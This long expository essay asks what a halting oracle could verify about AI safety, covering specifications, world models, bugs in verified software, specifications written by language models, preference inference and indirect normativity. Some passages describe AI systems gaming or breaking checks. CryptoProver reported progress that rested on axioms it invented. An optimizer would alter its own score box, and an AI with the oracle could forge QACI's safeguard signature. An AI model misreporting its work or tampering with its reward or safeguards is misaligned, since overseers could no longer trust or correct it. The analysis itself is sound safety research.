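K does nothing about mistakes in the other two parts. Suppose valve A sometimes takes eight seconds to close, but E assumes it takes at most five. K may correctly answer that valves A and B are never both open in E, but they may still both be open in the plant. Or suppose E is accurate, but the specification mentions only A and B when the dangerous combination is A and C. K's answer is again correct, but the plant is still unsafe.

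### Writing out "do not injure anyone"

Suppose a robot arm moves boxes in a warehouse where people also work, and its owner wants it not to injure anyone. The instruction is short and reasonable, but the halting oracle can't answer any question about it until someone has made several decisions.

The specification must first define which events count as injuries, in terms that a program can detect in a state of the world model. No program can detect an injury as such, but if the model tracks forces, a program can detect that the arm is pressing on a person with more than 150 newtons. This substitute misses a worker who trips while dodging the arm, and it counts a hard but harmless shove against a padded jacket as an injury.

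The control program outputs only numbers for the motors, so the model E must also calculate where the arm goes as a result, given its load and the wear on its joints. E must also specify how people can move. If people in E can move in any way, one of them can run into the arm at full speed, and K will correctly reject nearly every arm that does useful work. If they always stay behind a yellow line, K's verdict doesn't cover anyone who steps over it. A compromise is to let people go anywhere at up to two metres per second, which keeps the question Π1.

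The specification must also cover a long enough time span. A box that the arm stacks badly may fall on someone a month later, so E has to keep running after the arm has finished, perhaps even after someone has switched it off. How long an injury lasts can matter too. "No injury lasts more than 30 days" is Π1, because a violation shows on the thirty-first day. "No injury is permanent" is Π2, because it means that for every injury there is a later time at which the person has recovered. K can't decide it in general, since we can write a model in which the nth injury heals if and only if a program r halts on input n.

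The hardest decision is probably what counts as causing an injury. If the specification banned all injuries in the warehouse, the arm would fail it even when a worker was hurt by a shelf that collapsed for unrelated reasons. One remedy is to compare two runs of E, one with the arm working and one with the arm standing still. The arm causes an injury if a worker suffers it in the first run but never in the second. If E is fully specified, K can settle this for any one worker with two queries, one about each run.

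Usually, though, the requirement has to hold in every scenario that E allows. For every scenario and every injury in the run with the arm working, there must then be a time by which the same worker suffers that injury in the other run. This requirement is Π2, and K can't always decide it. Suppose, for example, that the arm immediately hits a worker in every scenario. In scenario n, a second machine runs r on input n and gives the same worker the same injury if r halts. By the definition above, the arm causes no injuries if and only if r halts on every input.

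We can bring the requirement back to Π1 by adding a time limit to the comparison, so that the arm is to blame unless the worker would have suffered the injury within an hour anyway. K can decide whether an arm meets that version, but it excuses an arm that hits someone whom another machine would have hit fifty minutes later. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether that is morally and legally acceptable before querying K.

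### Two wordings that look alike

Requirements that sound almost the same can be at different levels, even when nothing physical is involved. Suppose a program p reviews other programs and makes claims about whether they halt. We might require that p never wrongly assert that a program runs forever, or that p never wrongly assert that a program halts.

The first requirement is Π1. The claim "e runs forever on w" is wrong exactly if e halts on w, which running e on w would reveal after finitely many steps. So p violates the requirement if there is an n such that p, run for n steps on one of its first n inputs, claims that some e runs forever on some w when e halts on w within n steps. An ordinary program can check any given n, so one query to K determines whether such an n exists.

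The claim "e halts on w" is wrong exactly if e never halts on w, and no finite part of a run can show that. So p meets the second requirement exactly if, for every claim "e halts on w" that it makes, there is an s such that e halts on w within s steps. This is a Π2 statement. Deciding whether p meets the requirement is also Π2-complete, by the same construction as for the earlier ban on approving programs that run forever. If p claims that a program r halts on 0, on 1 and so on, then p is never wrong exactly if r halts on every input.

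Similarly, a customer who is wrongly told that a refund will never come discovers the mistake when it arrives, but one who is promised a refund that never comes just keeps waiting. A deadline helps here, as it did with response. If p may only assert that a program halts within a stated number of steps, the second requirement becomes Π1 as well. However, p then can't assert anything about programs that it can prove will halt but for which it can't bound the number of steps.

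### The program that does nothing

A program that does nothing obeys every pure prohibition that any program can obey. A pure prohibition is a list of forbidden finite sequences of visible actions, and a program violates it if the sequence of actions it has taken so far ever matches one on the list. For a program that does nothing, that sequence is always empty. It could violate the prohibition only if the empty sequence were on the list, and then every other program would violate it too, before doing anything.

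Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Pérez-Acle points out that this is more than a prohibition. The second clause imposes a duty. Pérez-Acle compares it to the requirement to answer every input, which is harder to certify than any prohibition.

The comparison is a little misleading, because a duty to prevent harm has a deadline, the moment the harm would occur. In the warehouse, "no one is ever injured, whatever the cause" is a requirement on the states of E. A motionless arm violates it if a shelf falls on someone the arm could have shielded. The requirement is still Π1, because any injury shows up in a finite part of a run. A requirement to answer every input is harder to verify because it sets no deadline for an answer.

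Asimov's stories are mostly about other difficulties, such as remote consequences and disagreement about what counts as harm. These are problems for the specification and the world model.

### What K can check about a specification

K can still detect some drafting mistakes. World models and specifications often include axioms, which are statements a proof may assume. If the axioms contradict one another, every statement follows from them, including the statement that a given program is safe. A program can search all proofs from the axioms and halt if it finds a contradiction, so one query to K about whether that program halts determines whether the axioms are consistent.

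This check would probably catch few of the mistakes that AI models make. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined annotations that language models wrote for VeriFast, a tool that verifies C programs. Only a small fraction were logically inconsistent. The models mainly struggled to write specifications that compiled and were sufficient for a proof.

Axioms can also be consistent but false. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that adds specifications and proofs to existing code. An early version reported that it had dealt with 97.1% of one library, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms the system had invented. K could test such an axiom directly if it is a Σ1 or Π1 statement about programs, such as the claim that a certain function never returns a negative number.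 It couldn't test an axiom that a sensor is always accurate to within two millimetres.

Another mistake is to write a condition that excludes everything or nothing. Many specifications consist of a precondition, which describes the inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes which outputs are acceptable. Every program passes if no input meets the precondition, and every program that returns something passes if every output meets the postcondition. When an ordinary program can test the conditions on any given input and output, one query to K is enough to detect either mistake.

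K can also compare two drafts. Suppose a team rewrites its list of forbidden sequences and wants to check that the new list includes everything on the old one. A search can go through all finite sequences and stop if it finds one that is on the old list but not the new one, and K determines whether the search will stop.

That comparison can give a false alarm, because different lists can forbid the same runs. The old list might contain "valve A opens, then valve B opens", while the new one contains only the sequences that extend this by one more event. Any endless run that breaks the old rule also breaks the new one, one event later. The team needs to know whether the new list forbids every run that the old list forbids, and K can't always answer that. Suppose the only possible events are a and b. The old list forbids any number n of a's followed by a b, and the new list forbids this only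 after s further events, where s is large enough for r to halt on n within s steps. The new list then covers the old one exactly if r halts on every input. If the new list must forbid each violation within ten further events, the question is Π1 again.

K could check whether a specification matches a trusted reference, which is difficult with current tools. *VeriContest* (2026), a test of how well AI models write verified programs, compares each generated specification with a reference. For preconditions, a model tries to prove that each version implies the other. For postconditions, the benchmark uses test cases instead, because current models can't reliably prove that two postconditions are equivalent. In *CLEVER* (2025), a similar benchmark, proofs that a specification matched the reference were consistently longer and harder to generate than proofs that the code was correct. If an ordinary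 program can test both conditions, K would need one query for each comparison, but somebody must already have written a correct reference.

Finally, whoever writes a specification can test it on sample programs that should pass or fail, which can catch errors that verification misses. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), AI models produced verified solutions for 108 of 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote different postconditions on different attempts, some of them wrong. The program's body passed verification every time, and only the test cases revealed the wrong postconditions.

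For a prohibition, K can decide whether every program on a list of good examples passes the test, even if the list is infinite. But K can't always decide whether every program on an infinite list of bad examples fails, because that can require knowing whether a program r halts on every input. For example, if the nth bad example runs r on input n and then opens the safe, they all fail exactly if r halts on every input. However long the list, examples reveal a misunderstanding only if at least one of them happens to involve it.

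### Faults in verified software

Formally verified software gives some idea of how often these mistakes occur in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three research systems that had machine-checked proofs and kept data consistent across several computers. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

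Most of the eleven correspond to errors in a world model. The system Chapar, for example, relied on an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. One lost packet could prevent a server's clients from ever seeing an update. K would not have helped, because the proof about a reliable network was correct.

One specification bug was an assertion in a Chapar client program that repeated the condition under which the program reached it, so it could never fail. K could detect this by searching all the values that satisfy the condition for one that makes the assertion false. The search has to include values that never occur in a real run. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish an empty assertion from a meaningful one that the program always satisfies.

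The other concerned IronFleet, whose specification didn't require the system to execute each request exactly once. IronFleet did discard duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, the altered system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that the guarantee, linearizability, didn't include exactly-once execution as they understood it. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug because applications generally expect that behavior. No oracle could have settled the disagreement, because it was about what "linearizability" should mean.

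The researchers then built a tool that disables random parts of a program to see whether it still passes. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that passed even though it no longer discarded duplicates. If the specification is a prohibition, K would immediately determine whether each altered program passes, but a person would still have to judge whether a change that passes is harmless.

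The worst of the three bugs in the tools could occur even with K, because it was in a program that read the verifier's output. That program overlooked a message that the verifier's prover had crashed, and so reported that incorrect programs had passed. It could also misread an answer from K. K would, however, remove errors in the core of a proof checker. Openwall (2026) describes a bug in Lean that allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, to pass both Lean's own checker and an independent one in July 2026.

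Verification is still useful. In four unverified systems of the same general kind, Fonseca and colleagues found reports of 12 protocol bugs from one year. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because those systems are much larger and have far more users. The pattern is similar for CompCert, a verified C compiler. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), it has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and the bugs people found were in its specification and its unverified parts.

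More recent cases give less reason to trust specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that include verified code. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. For ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, one formula had a wrong constant, another lacked a mathematical step, and one proof established something false. A verifier with K that used the wrong constant would reject correct code and could accept code with the same error.

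Cryspen, the libraries' developer, had disputed an earlier version of these findings. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes Cryspen's statement that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, also reports that HACL*, a library with 135,000 lines of C generated from verified code, has had several bugs in nine years of use.

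kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Another AI agent attacked the library with about 106 million test runs and found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find one in the software that runs Lean programs, and it crashed lean-zip with a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. The part of lean-zip that reads such files had no specification.

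One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data below a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This requirement is weak by itself, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The library's other proofs, which cover the details of the file format, have to rule out such functions.

### Specifications written by AI models

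If AI writes specifications in place of people, a program may pass verification against a flawed one. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The AI-written specification requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass. The precondition also excludes valid inputs such as "+". The real function still passed verification without errors.

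The largest test among these recent studies suggests that such problems are common. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three AI models each wrote a specification for every program, based on the problem's description and the program itself, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against each specification. The models ran with reasoning mode off, and stronger models have since appeared.

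A faithful specification should make verification fail for the wrong programs. The table shows how often each model wrote a faithful specification and how often a wrong program passed verification.

| Model | Faithful specifications, of 903 | Passed because the specification copied the bug | Passed because it was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
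| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

Most of the remaining specifications didn't compile or made the program fail for some other reason. The categories are approximate, because Wang and colleagues assigned them automatically from up to 40 test cases per program, and the labels agreed only moderately with human judgments. The team also couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been faithful.

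K would accept all 185 of the wrong programs that passed, because each meets its specification. It might accept more, since Frama-C may have rejected some programs only because it couldn't find a proof within 30 seconds.

Correct programs passed more often when the models wrote specifications from the code alone (22.7% over all three models) than when they also had the description (18.5%). One problem, for example, asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows in stages, and the program calculates it with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 had the description, it wrote a faithful specification that builds up the count stage by stage, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula agreed with it. With only the code, the model copied the formula into the specification, and the program passed at once.

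K would remove the incentive to copy, because it would decide just as easily whether the program ever departs from the stage-by-stage count. An author who doesn't have to worry about proofs can write the specification in whatever form is closest to the requirement.

Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's results. The share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25.0% to 29.5% on average, but for GPT-5.5 the number of such programs fell slightly, from 256 to 251. A failed check may mean that the program is wrong or that the specification is, and a model that guesses incorrectly will rewrite a good specification to fit a bad program. A failed check with K would be ambiguous in the same way.

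### Whether the approach can scale

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think that, with enough effort, it could produce working guarantees fairly soon. Recent progress on proofs supports them. In *VERINA*, a benchmark from May 2025, the best model wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and sound, complete specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% of its results. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested models on writing verified code for 12,504 given specifications. The success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in the Rust verifier Verus and 82% in Dafny. It also found that success at pure verification in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. A later version of CryptoProver fully verified a working cryptographic library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $467.

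Industry is adopting such methods too. Amazon runs a data-privacy component backed by more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library as engineers write it (Lean, 2026). Writing specifications can be useful in itself. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that the verification effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities but exposed missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation.

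These successes depended on a precise specification, which the warehouse lacks. People had to supply CryptoProver with the library's contracts, the statements of what its public functions must do. For cryptography, published standards define the right output for every input. Nobody has published a comparable definition of injury, and people who doubt that physical harm can be specified have good reason to think that faster proofs won't produce one. The verified systems of 2017 relied on false assumptions even about computer networks, which engineers had designed and documented.

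The doubt is weaker for some systems than for others. Engineers can specify limits on a robot arm's speed, force and distance from people, and make them strict enough to leave a margin for error. The guarantee then covers only those limits, so separate evidence has to show how well they prevent injuries. Such a guarantee seems achievable and useful, even if it doesn't rule out every injury. For an assistant that gives medical advice, harm depends on what people do after reading an answer, so the world model would have to predict their decisions. A wide enough margin for error would probably prevent the assistant from giving any advice.

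K would let the supporters make the world model as detailed as they liked, because the computation needed for verification would no longer limit its size. They could also allow for uncertainty by using thousands of rival models and asking, in a single query, whether the chance of an injury is at most one in a million in every model. But someone would still have to measure friction, worn joints and how people actually walk to find out whether any of those models matches the real warehouse.

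## Whether unlimited computation could supply the specification

The halting oracle K needs a specification before it can verify anything. Someone with unlimited computing power might hope to compute the specification, either by inferring what people want from what they do or by simulating people as they spend a thousand years thinking about what they want.

Recent writers on verification doubt that computation can supply the specification. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that since Lean checks proofs automatically, the only thing left to judge is whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant. *Defending the Loop* (Pesce, 2026) states that "nothing can guarantee that a specification satisfies its author". Software can help with the drafting once somebody has written a description of the program. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) uses language models to turn such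 ordinary descriptions into formal specifications, which detected more bugs in a collection of real faulty programs than earlier methods did.

### A test of understanding

In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses unlimited computing power to test whether we understand a problem. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 47 years later, but Shannon already knew what work a chess program had to do, which Poe had not known. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who can't state a program that would solve a problem in principle is "in some sense confused"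 about it.

Yudkowsky's imagined computers sometimes have powers that no ordinary program has, so we can apply the test with K. To forbid the robot arm from injuring anyone, we might rule out every state s for which Harm(s) is true, but K can't evaluate Harm until someone defines it. Yudkowsky warns against hiding a difficulty in a symbol like this. He imagines a programmer who writes the parts of a chess program that draw the board and read the moves, then discovers that nobody has explained how to calculate the "ideal goodness" of a move.

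In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares applies the test to a goal that is easy to define. Suppose a computer the size of Jupiter controls some factories and laboratories, and we want it to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others. We know how to find programs that predict the computer's sensor readings, by trying all programs up to some length and keeping those that fit. But no part of such a program is labelled as a carbon atom. K could determine whether the program ever reaches a state with a given checkable feature, but we don't know which feature corresponds to diamond. If a better program later represented protons and electrons instead of atoms, we would have to find the feature again.

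Soares contrasts this with tasks that come with a score. If a box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers, we know how to write a program that would get high scores by brute force. The score then serves as the specification. The box has to be indestructible, though, because otherwise the plan with the highest predicted score would very likely be to open the box and alter the score.

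A commenter on MIRI's post replied that if a problem seems impossibly hard even with unlimited computing power, its underlying assumptions may be wrong. They suggested testing populations of childlike AIs and propagating the safest designs. This is a reasonable objection to using the test to guide research, since people have trained programs to recognise cats without defining a cat. It does not help a verifier with K, because questions put to K must be exact, and whoever selects the safest designs still needs some way to recognise them.

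### One set of choices, opposite preferences

An AI might be able to infer the specification from people's behaviour, but not from behaviour alone. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano describes a plan in which an AI observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to make the world better according to them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the AI cannot infer those preferences without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes.

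Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what the person does in every situation, and the planner includes all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the policy we observe. They assume that we already know the whole policy, so better predictions of behaviour cannot make the plan work.

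Suppose a supervisor sets the speed of the warehouse arm. She chooses "fast" when the hall is empty and "slow" when people are near the arm. In the last hour of her shift, she chooses "fast" even when people are near. At least four explanations fit her choices.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Careful but tired | Fast work in an empty hall, and safety when people are near | Picks the best option, but overlooks people in the last hour |
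| Reversed | Slow work in an empty hall, and danger when people are near | Picks the worst option, but overlooks people in the last hour |
| Fully rational | Exactly what she does in each situation | Picks the best option |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |

To see why the first two explanations agree, suppose the careful supervisor scores "fast" +1 and "slow" −1 in an empty hall, and the opposite when people are near. If we reverse every sign and have her pick the lowest score instead of the highest, her choices stay the same. In the last hour she treats the hall as empty under both explanations, so she picks "fast".

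An AI that served her preferences would act differently under each explanation. Under the second, it would run the arm fast whenever people came near. Under the third, it would do so only in the last hour of each shift.

Any reward function can fit any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Asking the supervisor what she wants doesn't identify her reward function either, since her answers are more behaviour to explain. A person who wanted danger but always chose the action least likely to produce it might well say she wanted safety.

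### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity makes this rule exact by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No ordinary program can find this length for every object, but a verifier with K can. It goes through programs in order of length, uses K to skip those that never halt, and runs the rest until one produces the object. The verifier could therefore apply Occam's razor exactly to any finite record of behaviour.

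Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits a policy would not identify the right preferences. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fully rational and indifferent pairs are about that simple, because each adds only a few fixed lines of code to the policy. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because reversing the signs of the rewards and the planner's choice takes very little code.

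They also argue that for a real person, the explanation we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the policy, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views about which choices are irrational also differ between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

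This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. But the problem would remain even if the conjecture were false. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, its reversal would be only slightly longer, and such a small difference in length is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants safety or danger.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so we could avoid the result by designing a language in which the reasonable pair has the one-character code "0". But we would first have to know which pair was reasonable. Accounting for running time does not help either, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy.

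We might learn more about someone's goals from how they reach a decision than from the decision itself. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect her cards to win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. In this hand, the two goals give opposite rewards. If her decision procedure used a variable called "card estimate" or "player estimate", we could tell which goal she had, provided the name was accurate. The parts of a brain have no such names, so someone must first work out what they represent.

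### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". They propose adding a few normative assumptions, which state what kinds of preferences are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

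A common assumption is that people usually choose the better option and err at random. This rules out the reversed supervisor, who picks the worst option nearly all day. But if the real supervisor endangers people in the last hour of every shift, her error is not random, and a method that relies on this assumption will treat it as a preference. Researchers have therefore modelled particular errors, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a promising method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adapts it to a systematically irrational agent. Given a finite record and precise assumptions, K could help find the best explanation, but someone would have to supply the assumptions.

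Another proposal, MetaEthical.AI, starts from mathematical models of the world and of the human brains in it. It would work out a rational utility function for each brain and combine these with a social welfare function, according to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. A brain's rational utility function is the one its decision procedure would reach if it made better decisions without unrelated distortions of its values. In the discussion of the summary, a reader asked how to measure a distortion, and what "values" meant if they were separate from the utility function. Any answer would include a normative assumption.

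A commenter in the discussion *Formalize the meaning of "a value system for a physicalist agent"* is more optimistic. The commenter suggests that we wouldn't call something bias unless it really differed from true preference, and that nobody could find the difference better than a superintelligent AI. But a difference can be real without being deducible from behaviour. An AI could learn the standards people use to recognise mistakes, but its designers would have to tell it to apply those standards rather than just predict when people will invoke them.

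### Prediction with K

K would be much more useful for predicting what people will say. Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction feeds random coin tosses, as a program, to a universal machine, which can run any program. Let M(x) be the chance that the machine's output begins with the text x. Short programs contribute the most, because each extra bit halves the chance that the tosses produce a particular program. After seeing x, the method predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. If M(x) is 0.010 and M(x1) is 0.009, the predicted chance of a 1 is 90%.

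As with limits on risk, an ordinary program can only approximate M(x) from below, while a verifier with K can calculate it to any precision. The prediction is a ratio of such values, so the verifier can calculate it to any precision too, but an ordinary program's estimate of it may rise or fall at any time.

According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), Solomonoff's method learns very quickly if the data come from a computable source. If a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus some multiple of √E.

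K is enough for some versions of the method but not all. Some programs that contribute to M(x) print x and then nothing more. Leike and Hutter also consider a version that excludes every program that prints only finitely many digits. For some universal machines, this version cannot be calculated even with K. It depends on whether programs print infinitely many digits, the question Turing studied in 1936.

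Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, combines Solomonoff prediction with planning. It considers a very large class of possible environments, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Leike and Hutter prove that K is not always enough to find even a near-best action for the original version of AIXI with an unlimited future. One cause is that the original formula assumes the agent survives forever. They give a different formula, for which K is enough to find an action whose value is within any chosen margin of the best.

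K may still be unable to find an exactly optimal action. If two actions are both worth 0.7, K can calculate both values more and more precisely without ever establishing that they are equal. Leike and Hutter prove that for some environments, K cannot always find an exactly optimal action even if the agent knows which environment it is in. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a different agent that K could run exactly and that is optimal in a weaker, long-run sense.

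These results concern how well an agent can pursue rewards, and AIXI's designers still have to choose what to reward. Predictions made with K could help them choose. Suppose a safety inspector has labelled thousands of recorded scenes from the warehouse as acceptable or unacceptable. A program with K could use Solomonoff's method to predict her next label.

Solomonoff's guarantee covers the labels the inspector will give, not those she would give after ten years of thought. If she regularly overlooks a hazard, the correct prediction is that she will overlook it again. The guarantee may fail if she bases her labels on answers from K, because the source of the data might no longer be computable.

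### Goals defined by a long deliberation

Another approach is to define the goal as what people would conclude under better conditions. Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, gives the example of specifying an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. His idea was to simulate a person in an environment with powerful resources and adopt whatever values the person eventually decided on. He did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

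In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines U(w) as how good he would judge a world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. He then suggests replacing it with U′(a), how good he would judge an action a to be after the same process. The AI's designers would then not have to decide in advance how to assign probabilities to possible worlds, or what it means for an action to cause an outcome, because he could work these out while reflecting.

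Such a definition can be precise even if nobody could ever finish the calculation. An ordinary AI would have to estimate the result, but K can give it exactly if the simulated person and surroundings form an ordinary program that either stops with a finite verdict or runs forever. One query determines whether the program stops. If it does, further queries determine the verdict one bit at a time, even if the program would take a trillion years to run.

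| Form of deliberation | What a verifier with K can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program that may stop with a verdict | Decide whether it stops, and find the verdict |
| Never stops, but certain to revise its verdict only finitely often | Find the final verdict |
| Never stops, and may revise its verdict forever | Confirm that the verdict settles, if it does |
| The simulated people can consult K | Run the deliberation, but not always decide whether it stops |

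The second case works like the guessing programs discussed earlier, which change their guess only finitely often. In the third case, the requirement that the verdict settles is a persistence requirement on a single run. K can confirm that such a requirement holds when it does, but cannot always decide whether it holds.

K could also be used to search for the best possible world, but this might be dangerous. Suppose a simulated judge always reaches a verdict and gives each world a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Seven queries to K are enough to find the highest score any world receives, and an ordinary search can then find a world with that score. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* warns that an unrestricted search, such as the one in Christiano's proposal, would eventually find terrible worlds that meet our criteria and win over anyone who inspects them. A search with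 K would find the judge's highest-scoring world whether it was good or only extremely persuasive. More computing power makes this problem worse unless no bad world can persuade the judge.

### A goal that K cannot fully evaluate

The research organisation Orthogonal wants to write a formal goal that would lead to good outcomes, then build an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. Its main candidate for the goal is QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). In QACI, a person finds a question on a computer and later stores an answer. The goal depends on what the answer would have been if the computer had contained a different question.

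Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* expresses this in mathematics. The definition considers possible universes, locates the stored question in each, replaces it with another question of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and looks for the answer in the resulting future. It then interprets the answer as a mathematical expression that scores each action the AI could take.

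K would help with parts of this calculation, such as measuring how simple a hypothesis is. But the definition refers to the set of all programs that always halt, and K cannot decide which programs belong to it. If the answer can be any statement of arithmetic, no oracle in the sequence K, K′, K″ and so on can evaluate every possible answer. The definition would be easier for K if it admitted only programs that meet a stated time limit and required the answer to be an ordinary program that calculates the scores. Leake and Persson do not need an exact evaluation, because their AI only makes good guesses about the scores.

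Giving the AI access to K could also break a safeguard. The definition marks genuine answers with a signature that people can calculate but the AI doesn't have the computing power to. One suggestion is to use a signature that requires a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary computers. But K speeds up any finite calculation, so the AI could use it to find the signature.

### The choices that remain

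Indirect normativity can make the problem of specification easier, although someone must still choose the person, the question, the setting and the rule for reading the answer. The designers would not have to define injury themselves if they could choose someone who would think about it carefully and give that person good conditions for doing so.

But the choice of person can determine the result. Orthogonal acknowledges that QACI gives power to its human user, and considers this acceptable because QACI is meant to implement that person's values. If the people involved wanted as much diamond as possible, QACI would aim for that. In the warehouse, the owner and the workers might still disagree about acceptable speeds even after long reflection.

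In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, a commenter argues that people's basic norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that their environment, including competition for status, plays a big part in shaping those views. A simulated person who spends a thousand years alone might therefore reach different conclusions from one who spends them in a community, and the word "idealised" does not specify which environment K should simulate.

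The designers must also decide how to combine several people's conclusions. Suppose one plan has a value of 9 for one person and 1 for another, and a second plan has a value of 4 for each. Adding the values favours the first plan, by 10 to 8, while giving priority to the worse-off person favours the second. K can help calculate the values, but it cannot determine which rule is fair.

Leake and Persson's definition also involves more technical choices, including the exact question and the data that identify our world among all possible ones. Someone who could plant a copy of the question elsewhere might make the definition pick out the wrong answer, so the formula favours copies close in time to the expected one. K would follow these instructions exactly, including any mistakes.

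K could at least show which of these choices matter. Suppose the designers have accurate simulations of 1,000 combinations of person, question and setting, each of which may stop with a verdict. K can find all the verdicts and compare them. If they agree, the choice among these combinations makes no difference, although the verdicts might all share a mistake. If they disagree, the designers can examine the assumptions that caused the disagreement before trusting any verdict. The optimistic commenter suggests a similar test, in which a powerful mathematical oracle uses a proposed utility function to compare formally described scenarios. People could reject the function if it ranked an obviously terrible scenario above a good one.
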